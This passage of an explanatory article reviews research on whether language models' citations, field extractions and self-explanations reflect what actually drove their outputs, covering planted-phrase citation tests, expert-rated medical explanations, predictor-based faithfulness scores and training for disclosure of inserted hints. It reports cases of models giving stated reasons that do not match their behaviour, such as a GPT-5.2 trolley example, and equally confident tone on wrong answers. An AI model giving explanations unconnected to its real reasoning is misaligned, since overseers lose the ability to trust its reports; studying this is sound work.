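The percentages cover the cases in which the same statement appeared in the second answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

The paper's abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 percent of citations, which is too strong. The 57 percent is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under the most favorable of three conditions, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The documents in that condition were already on topic, so the added phrase may have made some of them look like real support. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may have cited the genuine source as well.

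The experiment doesn't show that the answers came from memory either. The documents were in the input when the model wrote its first, uncited answer, so it could have taken the answer from one document and then chosen a citation by matching words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that they studied only one model. Their results are good evidence for the narrower claim that a few matching words in a plausible document are often enough for the model to cite it.

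### From answering questions to filling fields

Extraction has the same weakness in one respect, since field values are short, like the planted phrases, and the source often comes after the value. LangExtract assigns the position with software that takes no part in the extraction and only matches words.

A language model is less likely to fill in a record from memory when the documents are private. It can state that Stockholm is in Sweden without reading the orchestra passage, but it can't recall the number on an unpublished invoice. If that number appears in both the document and the record, it almost certainly came from the document, though the model may have put it in the wrong field. The result for Command R+ is therefore most relevant to public facts, like those in DocRED. Fields with only a few possible values, such as "mass effect: present", carry a similar risk because the model can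 often guess the right value without using the document.

An engineer could adapt the test by adding the word "Sweden" to the sentence about the orchestra's players and checking whether the extractor starts quoting that sentence. Requesting the quotation before the value might also help. The value could then depend on the quotation, through the influence of earlier output that Walker and Ewetz trace, although the model might still not use it.

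### Medical explanations that match the text

When an extractor writes a reason in its own words, software can't check it by searching the source text, so researchers often ask experts to judge it. In *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, Li and Zhu (2026) had experts review explanations from gpt-3.5-turbo for 200 samples per task. The model was already several generations old when the study appeared. The last column of the table gives the share of samples whose explanations the experts marked as "faithful".

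| Dataset and task | F1, ChatGPT | F1, best trained model | Explanations marked faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShARe13, entities | 23.5 | 79.6 | 96% |
| CADEC, entities | 19.7 | 71.6 | 93% |
| CMeEE-v2, entities | 39.8 | 68.5 | 94% |
| CMeIE-v2, relations | 9.9 | 60.1 | 91% |
| CHIP-CDEE, clinical events | 26.1 | 65.8 | 95% |
| CHIP-CDN, diagnosis codes | 30.9 | 84.9 | 93% |

Li and Zhu call an explanation faithful if it is true to the *input text*. Checking this is useful because it catches invented symptoms and doses. But nobody altered a report to test what the output depended on, so the figures of 91 to 96 percent show only that ChatGPT's explanations stayed close to the source, not that they were faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

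In the relation row, 91 percent of the explanations passed even though the F1 was 9.9, meaning that most of the relations were wrong or missing. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence of correct extraction. Experts also found the reasons for individual items acceptable 88 to 95 percent of the time, but Li and Zhu counted only correct items. Approval was 76 to 81 percent for explanations of a sample's results as a whole.

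ChatGPT's explanations were as confident in tone for wrong answers as for correct ones. On ShARe13 its stated confidence averaged 81.4 for correct items and 81.1 for incorrect ones, and the difference was less than one point on every dataset. A reviewer could not have used either the tone or the number to find the incorrect records.

### Do explanations help predict the model?

Better evidence for self-explanations comes from a test that compares them with the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

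For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives this answer and the description of a similar patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

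Suppose the predictor is correct for 80 of 100 new patients without the explanations and 86 with them. The raw gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 percent. If the predictor had started at 60, the same 6 points would be a normalized gain of 15 percent. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help the predictor, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

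Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. The cases came from real datasets, and those in each pair differed in at most two features, which avoids the ungrammatical inputs that weaken many deletion tests. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with a raw gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points and a normalized gain of 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

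Part of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues still found most of the gain when they substituted an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was 28.0 to 33.2 percent with these explanations and 30.2 to 35.9 percent with the model's own. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

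Some explanations were worse than none. About 6 to 9 percent of explanations from the larger models in the comparison, and 15 percent from the smallest, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

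The cases were mostly yes-or-no questions about table rows rewritten as sentences, and Mayne and colleagues consider free-text output an open problem. One could test an extractor this way with the edited versions of the orchestra passage. If the extractor's stated reason for placing Riddarhuset in Sweden is that Stockholm is the Swedish capital, a predictor should expect "United States" when the passage places Stockholm in Maine. An extractor that relies on "-huset" would still return Sweden, so its explanation would have misled the predictor. But a predictor without the explanation might well make the same mistake, and the measured gain would then be zero even though the explanation was false.

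### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have also tried to train models to give more faithful self-explanations. No one can write the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on the model. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) therefore used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each text, then trained the model to name it. In other versions, they trained the model to mask the word or replace it so as to reverse the answer.

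An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it indicated reversed the model's prediction. For tweets labeled by sentiment, the share of faithful one-word answers rose from 12 to 30 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14 to 26 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Scores improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation. Training in one style also helped with the others.

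The final scores look low, but the test is hard to pass. The smaller model's training explanations named the most influential word that leave-one-out could find, yet removing that word reversed only 34 percent of the model's sentiment predictions. So most tweets probably had no single word whose removal would have changed the answer. A model that correctly named its most important word would still fail on those tweets, for the same reason that either of two redundant sentences in a scan report can look unimportant.

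Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, added text to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, they might add "secretly" to a story about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report. If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models by rewarding them for following this rule.

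The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 100 don't. If the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the score is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets zero.

| Inserted text and model | Before training | After, similar questions | After, new datasets |
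|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Hint such as a teacher's opinion, Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Hint such as a teacher's opinion, Qwen3 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The models clearly learned to disclose the type of insertion they trained on. Results were mostly poor outside those conditions, and the 0.69 highlighted in the abstract comes from one model and one type of insertion. Training on either hints or random words did little to help models disclose the other. On the original datasets, it raised a score from 0.05 to 0.18 at best.

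Before training, Cheah and colleagues also decided which insertions were influential. They never updated those labels, although training may have changed the models' answers, so they note that some of the improvement could come from changed answers instead of better disclosure. An extractor trained this way might learn to report that it followed a hint in the prompt, but there is no good reason yet to expect it to report using "-huset", which nobody inserted.

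The two projects defined a faithful explanation differently. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially about which of a model's explanations are faithful, so a vendor who reports a single score for an extractor should also say what the test changed and what counted as a pass.

### What a user can conclude

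| Result of the check | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds the quotation | The document contains these words, or similar ones if the match was approximate | Whether they support the value |
| A reader confirms that the passage supports the value | The document backs this record | Whether the extractor used the passage |
| Experts approve the written reason | The reason fits the document | Whether it had any connection with the output |
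| Explanations improve predictions of the model's answers | This model's explanations are informative on average, for similar tasks | Whether this particular one is misleading |
| Changing the quoted fact changes the value accordingly | The value depended on that fact in this document | What else it depended on, and whether other documents would give the same result |

A person approving the Riddarhuset record by hand needs only the checks in the first two rows. Anyone who wants to run the same extractor on thousands of articles without human review should try the check in the last row on a sample of them. Helsinki also has a Riddarhuset, and an extractor that relies on the name would place the Helsinki one in Sweden.
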